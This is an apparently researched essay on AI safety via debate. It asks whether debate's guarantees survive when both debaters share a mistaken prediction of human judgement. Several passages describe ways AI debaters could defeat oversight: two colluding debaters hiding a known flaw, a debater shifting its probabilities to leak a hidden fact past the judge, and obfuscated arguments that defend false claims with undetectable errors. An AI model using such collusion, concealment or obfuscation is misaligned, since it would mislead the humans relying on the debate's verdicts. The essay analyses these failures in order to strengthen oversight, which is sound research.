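# Whether the guarantees of AI debate survive errors that both debaters share

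## What debate theorems promise, and what a shared blind spot is

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* and proved that, in an idealised version, a judge with little time can settle questions far harder than any the judge could work out alone, provided both debaters play as well as possible. Later theorems replace some of the idealised assumptions with more realistic ones, but they still require at least one debater to be able to make the case for the truth. Two debaters that are copies of one model may both lack that ability on the same question.

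### The game, and how a judge gets by with little reading

Under the 2018 rules, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. After training, users can take the system's answer without a debate, since the debate's purpose is to supply a reward during training.

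Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a drug relieves chronic back pain. Forty published studies report that it does, and the agency considers the evidence sufficient if at least thirty of them are methodologically sound. Twelve are unsound because the researchers left every patient who quit the treatment out of the final count, and many of those patients quit because the drug was not helping. Only twenty-eight studies are sound, so the evidence does not suffice. The judge is an official with time to read one study properly. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, have read all forty. Alice argues that the evidence suffices, and Bob argues that it does not.

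Alice must first say how many studies are sound, and she says forty. She then splits that figure, claiming twenty sound studies in the first half of the pile and twenty in the second. The true total is twenty-eight, so at least one of those two figures is false, and Bob picks a half whose figure is false. Alice splits that half in turn, Bob chooses again, and after at most six splits they disagree about a single study, which Alice calls sound and Bob calls flawed. The judge reads it and finds the missing patients. The judge doesn't need to read the other thirty-nine, because whenever a total is false, at least one of the two figures that add up to it must also be false.

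Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers of up to *n* binary digits. Each extra digit doubles the numbers to search but adds only one split, and at the end the judge tests a single number for primality. Their theorem generalises this to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and a computation is usually considered feasible if its running time is polynomial. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one problem in PSPACE. For any such problem, there is a judge who works in polynomial time and for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

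The proof relies on alternating quantifiers. Let *H* be the judge's procedure and *q* the question. A judge who works alone can settle *H*(*q*). A judge who checks one debater's argument *x* can settle whether there is an *x* with *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. If that debater has an opponent, the judge can settle whether there is an *x* that the judge accepts for every reply *y*, or ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Each further round adds a quantifier, and the problems that can be expressed with polynomially many alternating quantifiers are exactly those in PSPACE, which is a textbook result.

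A debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments and replies. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because strong players chose it. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is better from one game between them, but would learn little about the best opening move from a game between two beginners. The theorem guarantees strong play by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited, never errs. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave experiments to determine whether debate works with people and real AI systems.

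### Completeness, soundness, and the case that neither covers

Real debaters have limited computing power, and no program computes what a careful person would think of a study. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds both facts into its definitions. It represents human judgement by an oracle, O, which is a black box that takes a question such as "Is study 7 sound?" and returns the answer a human would give. The debaters and the judge may all consult O, and the aim is for the judge to do so very rarely.

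Their guarantee has two halves. Let *L* be the set of true claims, *A* the honest defender of a claim, *B* its honest critic and *V* the judge, where *V* = 1 means that the judge accepts. For numbers *c* and *s* with *c* > ½ > *s*:

- Completeness: if *x* is in *L*, then for every opponent *B′*, the debate between *A* and *B′* ends with Pr[*V* = 1] ≥ *c*.
- Soundness: if *x* is not in *L*, then for every opponent *A′*, the debate between *A′* and *B* ends with Pr[*V* = 1] ≤ *s*.

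If O always gives the same answer to the same question, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, and the honest side always wins. The protocol first fixes one honest strategy for each side, which must run within a modest time limit. That strategy must then succeed against all opponents, including those with unlimited time. In these definitions, an "honest" debater follows the prescribed truthful strategy and has whatever abilities the strategy requires, so a sincere debater that cannot find the bad half of the pile does not qualify.

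Because the drug claim is false, the relevant half of the theorem is soundness, which guarantees that a Bob who plays *B* defeats any Alice. But if Bob trusts the twelve flawed studies, as Alice does, the debate is between some *A′* and some *B′*, a pair that neither clause covers. The theorem then implies nothing about how the debate ends. A wrong verdict wouldn't contradict the theorem either, since a counterexample would need an honest debater that lost.

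The theorem is compatible with either verdict. If the rules assign Bob the "no" side, he can pick halves at random, in proportion to their size, and will reach one of the flawed studies twelve times in forty. When he does, the judge reads the study and rejects the claim. If the debaters choose their own answers, as the 2018 rules allow, both say yes and have no disagreement to narrow down.

The theorems concern optimal play, and a mistaken Bob is not playing optimally. Whether training would correct him depends on whether it can reach *B*. In game theory, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If *B* were available to Bob, he would gain by switching to it, so the mistaken pair would not be in equilibrium. If training cannot reach *B*, the mistaken pair may be stable, with neither player able to do better. A later result also depends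 on which strategies are available. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly, and it defines the game over fixed, finite sets of strategies.

In the 2018 paper's one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two players chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other committed to a false one. Irving and colleagues fixed in advance which player was honest, which is a reasonable way to test whether honesty is an advantage, but it meant that no game had two players who both misread the digit.

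### An older assumption: one of the two is right and knows how to show it

The condition that one debater is honest is older than AI debate. Complexity theorists had already studied refereed games, in which a weak verifier questions two powerful rival provers. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, trace the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*. Each prover sends the verifier private messages, one arguing that a statement is true and the other that it is false. The best-known results are in Feige and Kilian's *Making games short* (1997). As Kol and Raz summarise them, one round of such a game decides exactly the problems in PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds decide exactly those in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Kol and Raz note in a parenthesis that the model assumes the prover who is right is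 honest and follows the protocol, while the verifier does not trust the other prover at all.

Their formal definition requires that for each fixed input one of the provers follows the protocol, and the verifier need not know which. On this reading, the guarantee allows Alice to be the competent debater on some questions and Bob on others, as long as they never both fail on the same question.

Cryptographers have put the same premise to practical use. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) show how a client with a weak computer can give a calculation to several servers and be sure to identify the correct result as long as at least one server is honest. They built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

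The premise is modest for servers, because the client supplies a program with one correct output, and a server that wants to be honest only has to run it. In a debate about human judgement, a debater that wants to be honest may still be wrong, because it has no program for "what would a careful methodologist say about study 7?" and has to guess. The theorem gives the judge and the debaters the same O, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues are explicit that training works differently. A human rater answers when the judge consults O, whereas a debater consulting O predicts the human answer from knowledge acquired in pre-training or in earlier debates.

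### Shared false belief, shared inability, and their neighbours

We call the debaters' forecast the predicted oracle, written Ô. A shared blind spot is a set of questions on which both debaters use the same Ô and that Ô differs from O. In the drug review, it consists of the question "Is this study sound?" asked about each of the twelve flawed studies. O answers no to all twelve, while both debaters' Ô answers yes.

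A shared blind spot can take two forms. In a shared false belief, both debaters confidently give the same wrong answer. Alice and Bob see that the patients who quit are missing from the count, regard this as ordinary practice, and would each say that forty studies are sound. ("Belief" here can mean just the answer a system gives when its reward depends on being right.) In a shared inability, both know or suspect that something is wrong, but neither can locate it. For example, the average benefit across the forty studies might be implausibly large, so both debaters infer that many of the studies must be flawed. Yet each would still say that any particular study is probably sound. Bob can honestly say that Alice's total is too high without knowing which half to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their 2026 protocol around this difficulty, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

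Collusion can produce the same wrong verdict for a different reason, because two colluding debaters know about the missing patients and keep quiet. Irving and colleagues raise this possibility when they consider rewarding both debaters for joint honesty. Nobody has a prior definition of honesty for the judge to apply, so the pair could agree on lies that fit together. Irving and colleagues' answer is to keep the game zero-sum, so that a colluder who exposes the flaw collects the reward. A Bob who shares Alice's blind spot already has this incentive to point out a flawed study, but he cannot tell which studies are flawed. A stronger reward may encourage him to search more, but he would not know what to look for from the reward alone.

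Errors by the judge are a separate problem. A judge may hold a false opinion so firmly that no argument shifts it, and Irving and colleagues worry about debates that depend on premises both debaters accept and the human rejects. Their remedies include majority votes of several judges, better instructions and practice. In a shared blind spot, the judge is still competent. The official would give the right answer if handed one of the twelve studies and asked about it. But if the debate never led to one of those studies, a panel of five officials would do no better than one.

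How easily a shared error survives depends on what the judge does with points that nobody disputes. In one example from the 2018 paper, the debaters argue over the last line of a four-line proof in category theory. The judge does not know what the terms mean but can rule on the last line because both debaters accept the first three. In an informal game that people play over a hidden photograph, each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Bob does not use his to contradict Alice's claim about a colour, he is taken to admit that the claim is true. These conventions keep debates short, and they are safe when the opponent can recognise a false claim. But they also let a falsehood that both debaters accept affect the verdict without being examined. The 2018 paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", does not apply in that case because neither debater is lying.

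### Why copies of one model tend to err together

Debate needs opponents of similar strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues get equal strength through self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system trains against itself. Both debaters use the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Irving and colleagues even consider letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which they describe as a single agent competing against itself. The paper draws no conclusion about shared errors, but one follows easily from this setup. Two copies with the same weights have learned the same things from the same text. Although they argue different sides, respond to different preceding words and choose their own words partly at random, their Ô is nearly the same.

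A second copy of the model can catch errors the first makes by chance, but not errors that both copies always make. Suppose, using invented rates, that the model misjudges a study in one reading out of ten, at random. Two independent readings are both wrong in one case out of a hundred, so the second copy catches nine in ten of the first copy's mistakes. Now suppose instead that the model always misjudges one kind of study, which makes up a tenth of the literature. Both copies are then wrong on the same tenth of studies, and the second copy catches none of the first's mistakes. The error about the missing patients is of this second sort.

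Both debaters can also lose their skill at criticism at the same time. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which the debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out flaws because there are none to point out, and then lose for a while to a debater that has gone back to lying. Debaters that share weights forget the same things.

Self-play can still correct some shared errors. When Bob must argue "no", he has reason to try anything, and even blind guessing leads the judge to a flawed study twelve times in forty. Each time, the official's verdict is a piece of O that training can use to correct Ô. After enough such verdicts, both copies might learn that leaving out the patients who quit is a flaw. The errors most likely to survive are therefore those that debates seldom bring before a human, for instance because both copies open with the same answer. How common such errors are in current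 AI models is an empirical question.

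## Doubly-efficient debate when both debaters mispredict the same human judgements

While the 2018 game needs several exchanges to narrow a dispute to one study, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs only one. Alice writes out her entire working, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater does little more work than the problem itself requires, and the judge does far less.

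### How one checked step settles a long computation

The debate concerns a computation *M*, which can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. For the drug review, *M* might read: "Ask of each study whether it is sound. Count the yeses. If there are at least thirty, answer yes." Some steps are mechanical, like the counting, and some put a question to the human-judgement oracle O. Write *M*(O) for the answer that *M* gives when O supplies the judgements. In the drug review *M*(O) is no, because O finds only twenty-eight sound studies. A debate in which Alice defends "yes" runs as follows:

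1. Alice writes down the result of every step of *M*, from first to last.
2. Bob works through *M* himself and names a step where Alice's entry is wrong, together with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and works out what the step should give. If the step is a question to O, the judge asks a human. Alice wins if her entry is right and loses if it is wrong.

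If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one entry must fail to follow from the entries before it, since a record with no wrong step ends in the right answer. A Bob who can run *M* will find such an entry. If every entry is right, Alice survives whichever one he names. For a computation of *T* steps with questions of length *l*, each honest debater needs time on the order of *T* log *T* and the judge needs time on the order of *l* log *T*. The judge consults a human at most once, however long the computation is. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a halving version, in which the judge's time grows with the memory that *M* uses.)

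Two debaters are needed because human judgement is a black box. Some of the best-known theorems in complexity theory show that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier about an enormous computation, but they require a precise mathematical description of every step and fail once the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. A theorem that holds whatever the oracle answers is said to relativise. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The 2023 theorems relativise because their proofs never use the content of O's answers, so they hold equally for an oracle whose answers are wrong.

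### What happens when both debaters use Ô

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that because the debaters consult Ô instead of people, training needs only as many human judgements as the judge requests. After training, the debate still runs when someone asks the system a real question, but it uses no human judgements, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not analyse two debaters with the same wrong forecast, but the outcome follows from their protocol. Alice runs *M* with Ô and records each step. Bob checks her record by running *M* with Ô himself. Every entry matches, so he has nothing to dispute and the debate ends with *M*(Ô). In the drug review, Alice records forty yeses, a count of forty and the answer yes, and Bob gets the same.

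In deployment, where everyone relies on Ô, the theorem still applies in full. It guarantees that an honest debater can defend the correct value of *M*(Ô), but not that this value equals *M*(O), the intended result.

Bob's silence is also compatible with a record that is nearly all correct. The judge checks only whether an entry follows from the entries it depends on. Alice's count of forty follows from forty yeses, so a judge who checked the count would pass it. Only the twelve entries inside the blind spot fail the test. In a longer computation, an early wrong answer might send *M* down a branch it should never have entered, and every later step on that branch could still pass.

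The protocol still works outside the blind spot. Suppose the pile held a forty-first study whose researchers had let doctors choose which patients got the drug, and both models knew that raters would reject it. If Alice recorded it as sound, Bob would point to that entry, a human would agree with him, and Alice would lose. The same goes for bad arithmetic or a misquoted result. Any isolated departure from a judgement that both debaters predict correctly is as risky for Alice as before.

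When both models mispredict the same human judgement, Bob objects to correct answers. If Alice happened to record one of the twelve flawed studies as unsound, Bob would mistake this for an error and object. During training, a human would side with Alice, and both models could learn from the ruling. In deployment there is no human to ask, so Bob's objection to the only correct entry among the twelve would go uncorrected.

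This also undermines the argument that self-play is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in any protocol that meets their definition, the debater on the correct side has a strategy that earns the higher expected payoff and can be carried out in a reasonable time. But that strategy needs O. If Alice and Bob can only play strategies based on Ô, Alice gets the higher expected payoff in the drug review even though she is wrong, because Bob still loses more often than he wins if he challenges entries blindly.

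### How little of the record the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. In their version of the protocol, the computation is a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice lists the value of every gate. Bob either accepts the list or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the name, then Alice's values for that gate and its inputs.

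Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂ *s* bits, so the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 for a circuit of a million gates. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge cannot do much better, because any such debate needs at least log₂ *n* queries. Letting the judge choose queries at random, with an error rate of up to a third, reduces that minimum by at most three queries. The paper's main figure is around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. It holds for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, up to a constant factor that depends on the problem.

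Most of those bits specify where the judge should look. The judge can confirm an error with little work once Bob has found it by checking a million gates. If Bob accepts the list, the judge returns Alice's answer without checking any of her entries. In that case, twenty-three bits are enough only if Bob would have recognised a wrong gate. The 2026 theorems ensure that he would by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power and a fixed mathematical function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave debaters with limited computing power, and queries about human values, as open problems.

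A judge could also check entries that nobody disputes, which is a different way of spending human time and needs its own analysis.

### Bounding the damage by running both computations side by side

The debate returns *M*(Ô) when people want *M*(O), so the damage depends on how often the two differ. A coupling argument gives a simple bound on this frequency. Coupling two random processes means running them on the same random choices, so that any difference between them must have an identifiable cause.

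Run *M* twice on the same input with the same coin flips, once with O and once with Ô. The two runs ask the same opening question. If it lies outside the blind spot *S*, they get the same answer and so ask the same next question, and so on. They can separate only when they reach a question in *S*, and if they never reach one they give the same output. Therefore

Pr[*M*(Ô) ≠ *M*(O)] ≤ Pr[*M* asks a question in *S*],

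where the probability covers both the choice of problem and the coin flips. It makes no difference whether the right-hand side refers to the run with O or the run with Ô, since both reach *S* at the same moment or not at all. The inequality is not in the 2023 paper, but it needs nothing beyond the definition of *M*.

If a health agency commissions a thousand reviews and thirty of them include a study with missing patients, at most thirty verdicts can be wrong for that reason, and the true number may be lower. In the drug review, *M*'s queries cover all forty studies, so they are certain to enter the blind spot, and the verdict is wrong. If the agency had required twenty-five sound studies instead of thirty, the verdict would have been right despite twelve wrong answers, because the true count of twenty-eight and the mistaken count of forty would both have passed.

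The bound concerns whole computations, and a rare kind of question can affect most of them. Suppose one question in a hundred lies in the blind spot and each review contains two hundred questions. If the blind-spot questions are distributed independently, about 87% of reviews contain at least one. If they all fall in the same few reviews, the figure could be as low as 1%. Estimating the reliability of a long debate therefore requires knowing how a model's errors cluster as well as its error rate on single judgements.

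Training can also push the debaters toward the blind spot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their protocol to open-ended problems, where Alice first proposes a solution, called a witness, and *M* then checks it. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice produces a research plan that justifies each step, and *M* checks the plan before carrying it out. A claim is true if some witness passes the check with O. If a claim is false, every witness fails with O, so any witness that passes with Ô must lead *M* into the blind spot. In training, Alice is rewarded for finding witnesses that Bob cannot fault. When she defends a false claim, that reward pushes her to search for the errors that she and Bob share, even though neither knows the errors exist. The coupling bound still holds, but the probability in it now depends on how hard Alice searches.

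### When human answers vary

Because raters disagree, the 2023 paper's main theorem treats O as random. Given a question *z*, O returns 1 with some probability, which one can think of as the share of raters who would say yes. The computation's answer is then random too, and the computation counts as settling a claim if its probability of answering 1 is above ⅔ when the claim is true and below ⅓ when the claim is false.

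Small errors could add up over a long computation, so the theorem restricts how sensitive *M* may be. A computation is *K*-Lipschitz at O if, for any other oracle O′,

|Pr[*M*(O) = 1] − Pr[*M*(O′) = 1]| < *K* · max over *z* of |Pr[O(*z*) = 1] − Pr[O′(*z*) = 1]|.

If the probability of each human answer changes by at most β, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*β. Any computation of *T* steps satisfies this condition for some *K* proportional to *T*. The theorem is most useful when *K* is a small constant, because the judge may need a number of human answers proportional to *K*².

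In each round, Alice states a probability for the next entry. The debaters then draw that entry at random, each contributing a random number so that neither controls the result. Bob may object in any round. If he does, the judge collects fresh human answers to that question and compares the share who answer yes with Alice's figure. In the caffeine example, Alice states a three-quarters chance that a rater would see a clear flaw in some study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. If Bob never objects, the last entry is the verdict.

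"Close enough" depends on *d*, which is 150*K* rounded up. An honest debater estimates each probability by simulating O many times, and the proof requires that estimate to fall within 1/(8*d*) of the truth. Bob objects if Alice's figure differs from his estimate by at least 1/(2*d*). The judge rules against Alice if her figure differs from the human share by at least 1/(4*d*). Then an honest Alice wins with a true claim at least three times in five, and a false claim wins against an honest Bob at most two times in five. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes either result as reliable as one likes.

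### A small bias on every question

Suppose both debaters overestimate every probability by the same amount β. If 75% of raters would say yes, for example, both predict 75% plus β. The consequences below follow from the published thresholds, but the 2023 paper does not state them.

When the debaters are equally biased, Alice's figures and Bob's estimates are both too high by β, so the bias cancels when Bob compares them. He would object only if sampling error alone drove the two figures 1/(2*d*) apart. By the tail bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the chance of this anywhere in the debate is below one in twenty million. Bob therefore stays silent, and the debate returns 1 with essentially the probability that *M*(Ô) returns 1. By the Lipschitz condition, that probability is within *K*β of the correct one. For a true claim, the correct probability is above ⅔, so the debate's probability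 stays above ½ as long as *K*β is less than ⅙. For a false claim, it likewise stays below ½. The majority verdict is therefore right for any shared bias below about 1/(6*K*).

The biased Alice can lose to an opponent who knows O, even when her claim is true and she reports her sincere estimate. When the opponent objects at the first question put to a human, the judge compares her estimate with the human share and finds a gap of about β. Once β exceeds 1/(4*d*), or roughly 1/(600*K*), she loses most of these disputes. This doesn't contradict the completeness guarantee, because Alice lacks the accurate forecast that the theorem requires of an honest debater.

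A biased Bob is about as vulnerable. An Alice who knows O can defend a false claim by reporting a probability that is too low by a little less than the 1/(4*d*) that the judge tolerates. Bob's estimate is too high by β. If β is just over 1/(4*d*), the gap between their numbers reaches 1/(2*d*), so Bob objects and the judge rules for Alice.

For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the thresholds are as follows.

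| Quantity | Formula | Value for *K* = 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error that the proof allows in an honest debater's estimate | 1/(8*d*) | 0.08 |
| Gap at which the judge rules against Alice | 1/(4*d*) | 0.17 |
| Gap at which Bob objects | 1/(2*d*) | 0.33 |
| Shared bias below which the majority verdict stays right | 1/(6*K*) | 16.7 |

If both debaters in the caffeine review share a bias of five points, Alice reports 80% where the raters' share is 75%, Bob also estimates 80%, and the debate continues. A true claim still wins more than 61% of the time, so the majority verdict is correct. Against an opponent who predicts the raters accurately, Alice loses as soon as the judge sees 75%, because five points is thirty times the error the judge allows. An accurate opponent can therefore make the verdict worse in a debate where the shared bias had not made it wrong, though losing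 such debates during training would also push Alice towards better forecasts.

The hundredfold difference between 1/(6*K*) and 1/(600*K*) comes largely from cautious constants. With *K* = 1, a single dispute would take about twenty million human answers, far more than anyone would collect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and advise readers who are in doubt to trust the constants in that version. A smaller *d* would make the judge more lenient, but the proof lets a dishonest Alice shift each probability by up to 1/*d*, and the verdict is safe only if *K*/*d* stays below ⅙, so the judge's threshold of 1/(4*d*) cannot exceed about 1/(24*K*). Whatever the value of *d*, some biases that are harmless when shared will therefore make a debater lose to a better-informed opponent.

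Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a bias that only Alice has. Alice deliberately shifts all her figures up or down by a constant to leak a hidden fact to readers of the debate, while Bob has accurate access to O. They prove that if the shift is below 1/(16*d*), Alice's probability of winning is within roughly 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation returns 1. The proof couples the real debate to a simulated one in which Bob's objections have no effect. For *K* = 1 the limit is 1/2400, so Alice has some room to deviate even when Bob is fully competent, but far less than when he shares the bias.

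As a remedy, Holland and colleagues also propose letting Bob object to a drift over many rounds as well as to one bad figure. If he can challenge the last *W* rounds, an Alice whose figures are shifted by a constant 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. The judge must then audit *W* rounds instead of one. The remedy would not help against a shared bias, because Bob looks for drift by comparing Alice's figures with his own, which have drifted equally. If he challenged anyway, the judge would uphold the challenge, since the judge compares Alice's figures with real human answers.

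### A large error on a few questions

The stochastic protocol's guarantee does not cover shared blind spots in general. The 1/(6*K*) margin applies to an error that is small on every question, but the missing-patients error is very large on a few. Perhaps 5% of careful methodologists would call one of the twelve studies sound, while both debaters predict that 95% would. The Lipschitz condition limits the change in the final probability to *K* times the largest error on any question, which here is 90 points. With *K* = 1, the final probability could move by up to 90 points, so the bound is too weak to be useful.

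The condition ignores how often *M* asks each question. For example, one procedure might ask a rater whether the largest trial is sound and return the answer, while another picks one of the forty studies at random, asks a rater about that study, and returns the answer. Both have *K* = 1. If the debaters are wrong about the largest trial by 90 points and right about everything else, the Lipschitz bound is 90 points for both procedures. The first procedure's output does move by 90 points, but the second's moves by only 90/40, or 2.25 points.

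Coupling can tell these cases apart. Let *z*₁, *z*₂, … be the questions that *M* asks when it runs with O, and let δ(*z*) be the gap between the two oracles' probabilities of answering 1 to *z*. If both runs use the same random number to draw each answer, they separate at question *z* with probability δ(*z*). Adding up over the run gives

|Pr[*M*(Ô) = 1] − Pr[*M*(O) = 1]| ≤ E[δ(*z*₁) + δ(*z*₂) + …].

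This reproduces both figures in the example. If the debaters are wrong by 90 points about all twelve flawed studies, the random procedure moves by 27 points, more than the 16.7 that the majority verdict can withstand.

The Lipschitz bound is better when *M* averages many judgements that are all slightly off, because the coupling bound adds up errors that averaging would dilute. The coupling bound is better when the errors are large but *M* rarely queries the judgements they affect. Neither bound helps when both debaters get a decisive question badly wrong, and Bob does not object, because he also predicts 95%.

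### The open question, and the nearest answers

In their open problems, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a model which simulates human judgement very accurately on any query may be too powerful to be realistic, and they ask whether the debaters could use an approximately correct oracle, O′, instead. They also ask, about the judge, whether debate can still work if O itself is wrong on some limited or randomly chosen set of questions. A shared blind spot falls under the first question, with the added condition that both debaters have the same O′. The derivations above suggest that any positive answer will depend on what "approximately" means. If both debaters share an O′ that is slightly wrong on every question, the harm is limited, but a shared O′ that is wrong on only 1% of questions may ruin most long computations.

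Later theorems cover related cases. In Holland and colleagues' theorem, Alice is biased but Bob is accurate. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, so they remove Bob and ask when a single prover can convince a judge about a computation that consults an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method works for every such computation. If the output depends on every one of many unpredictable oracle answers, the judge has to check them all.

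Chen and colleagues therefore consider ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of the prover's recorded answers against O, without an opponent, and the number of checks needed is on the order of 1/ε. If some questions depend on the answers to others, the version with the strongest security guarantee multiplies this by the number of layers of dependence. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one oracle query if a low-degree polynomial can represent the oracle, but human judgement is unlikely to have such a simple form.

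The definition of ε-robustness also sharpens the coupling bound for debaters who share Ô. If *M* is ε-robust and at most a fraction ε of the questions in its run with Ô fall inside the blind spot, then *M*(Ô) = *M*(O), and Bob's silence does not change the result. The drug review is far from meeting this condition. The debaters supply twelve mistaken yeses, and two are enough to change the verdict because there are twenty-eight sound studies and the threshold is thirty.

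Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against errors that differ between phrasings or people. But if both models think it is normal to leave out the patients who quit, they will probably make the same wrong forecast for every phrasing. Chen and colleagues leave formalising redundancy and finding out which realistic oversight tasks are robust to future work.

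Another approach relies on the choice of *M*. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates the debate protocol from the computation it verifies, and explicitly assumes that *M*(H) is safe, where H is the human oracle. This assumption includes robustness to noise and systematic mistakes in people's answers. The designer of *M* would have to decide when it consults people and whether it takes counterarguments into account, so that its results are safe even when people err. This addresses errors by the judges. But if the debaters share a blind spot, the debate yields *M*(Ô), and an *M* that compensates for the known weaknesses of people may not compensate for those of the models predicting them.

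## Prover-estimator debate when neither debater can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step of her working in a form a human could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that written version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Debaters can avoid writing it all out by splitting claims into subclaims and pursuing only one at each stage, as in the 2018 game. But when neither debater can locate the flaw, Bob can only guess which subclaim to pursue.

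### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people over physics problems. The judges had passed a test of attention and reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong, so the problems were still hard for them. Dishonest debaters could often build what the paper calls an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error but gives no clue to where it is. Neither debater can find the error, because a few bad steps are enough to invalidate the argument and it is too long to search. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

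They give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false statement *F*. Alice picks a statement *P* that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*P*" and "*P* implies *F*". If *P* is true, the second claim is false. If *P* is false, the second claim is true. Exactly one of her two claims is therefore false, with even odds as to which. She can defend each claim in the same way. For *P*, she picks a new statement *Q* and claims "*Q* implies *P*" and "(*Q* implies *P*) implies *P*". After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

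The best-known example concerns prime numbers. Let *N* be the product of two very large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that *N* is composite (not prime) without finding a factor. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding one. Alice claims that *N* is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains one. Both debaters can run the test, so Bob knows that at least one of the interval claims is false, but he would have to factor *N* to say which. If the rules make him choose an interval, he can only guess, and after *d* splits into *q* parts he reaches the flaw about once in *q*^*d* debates.

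Honest arguments can look much the same. A debater who says that *N* is composite must defend a proof that the test works, and an opponent can reply that the proof surely contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument whose soundness is disputed, and neither debater can point to a bad step. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest and almost always correct if it is dishonest. Barnes and Christiano concede that an honest debater could probably overcome this problem in the example by explaining that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of *N*. They found no similar way to tell honest from dishonest arguments in the physics case. They concluded that debate can establish trust only in arguments that are short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless many steps fail.

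### The protocol, step by step

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, Alice, the prover, splits each claim into subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities and no longer has to point at a flaw. The debate has *d* levels of splitting, with *q* subclaims at each level. A fixed rule, *M*_D, combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, for example "true if every subclaim is true". The protocol also sets a stability parameter ρ and suits arguments in which subclaim errors at rate ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

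1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob states his probability *p* that it is. The judge draws "true" with probability *p* and "false" otherwise. Alice receives 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if the draw agrees with her answer.
2. Alice reports whether *p* is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
3. Alice splits the claim into *q* subclaims. Bob gives a probability to each of the 2^*q* possible combinations of answers, which covers how the subclaims might fail together as well as how likely each is to fail.
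4. The judge draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies *M*_D, which gives a result *m* of 1 or 0. Alice receives her report times (*m* − *p*), divided by ρ^*k*, where *k* is the number of levels left, counting this one.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for that subclaim becomes the new *p*, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. After *d* splits, the claim is simple enough for a human. Alice reports on *p* once more and receives her report times the difference between the human's answer and *p*.

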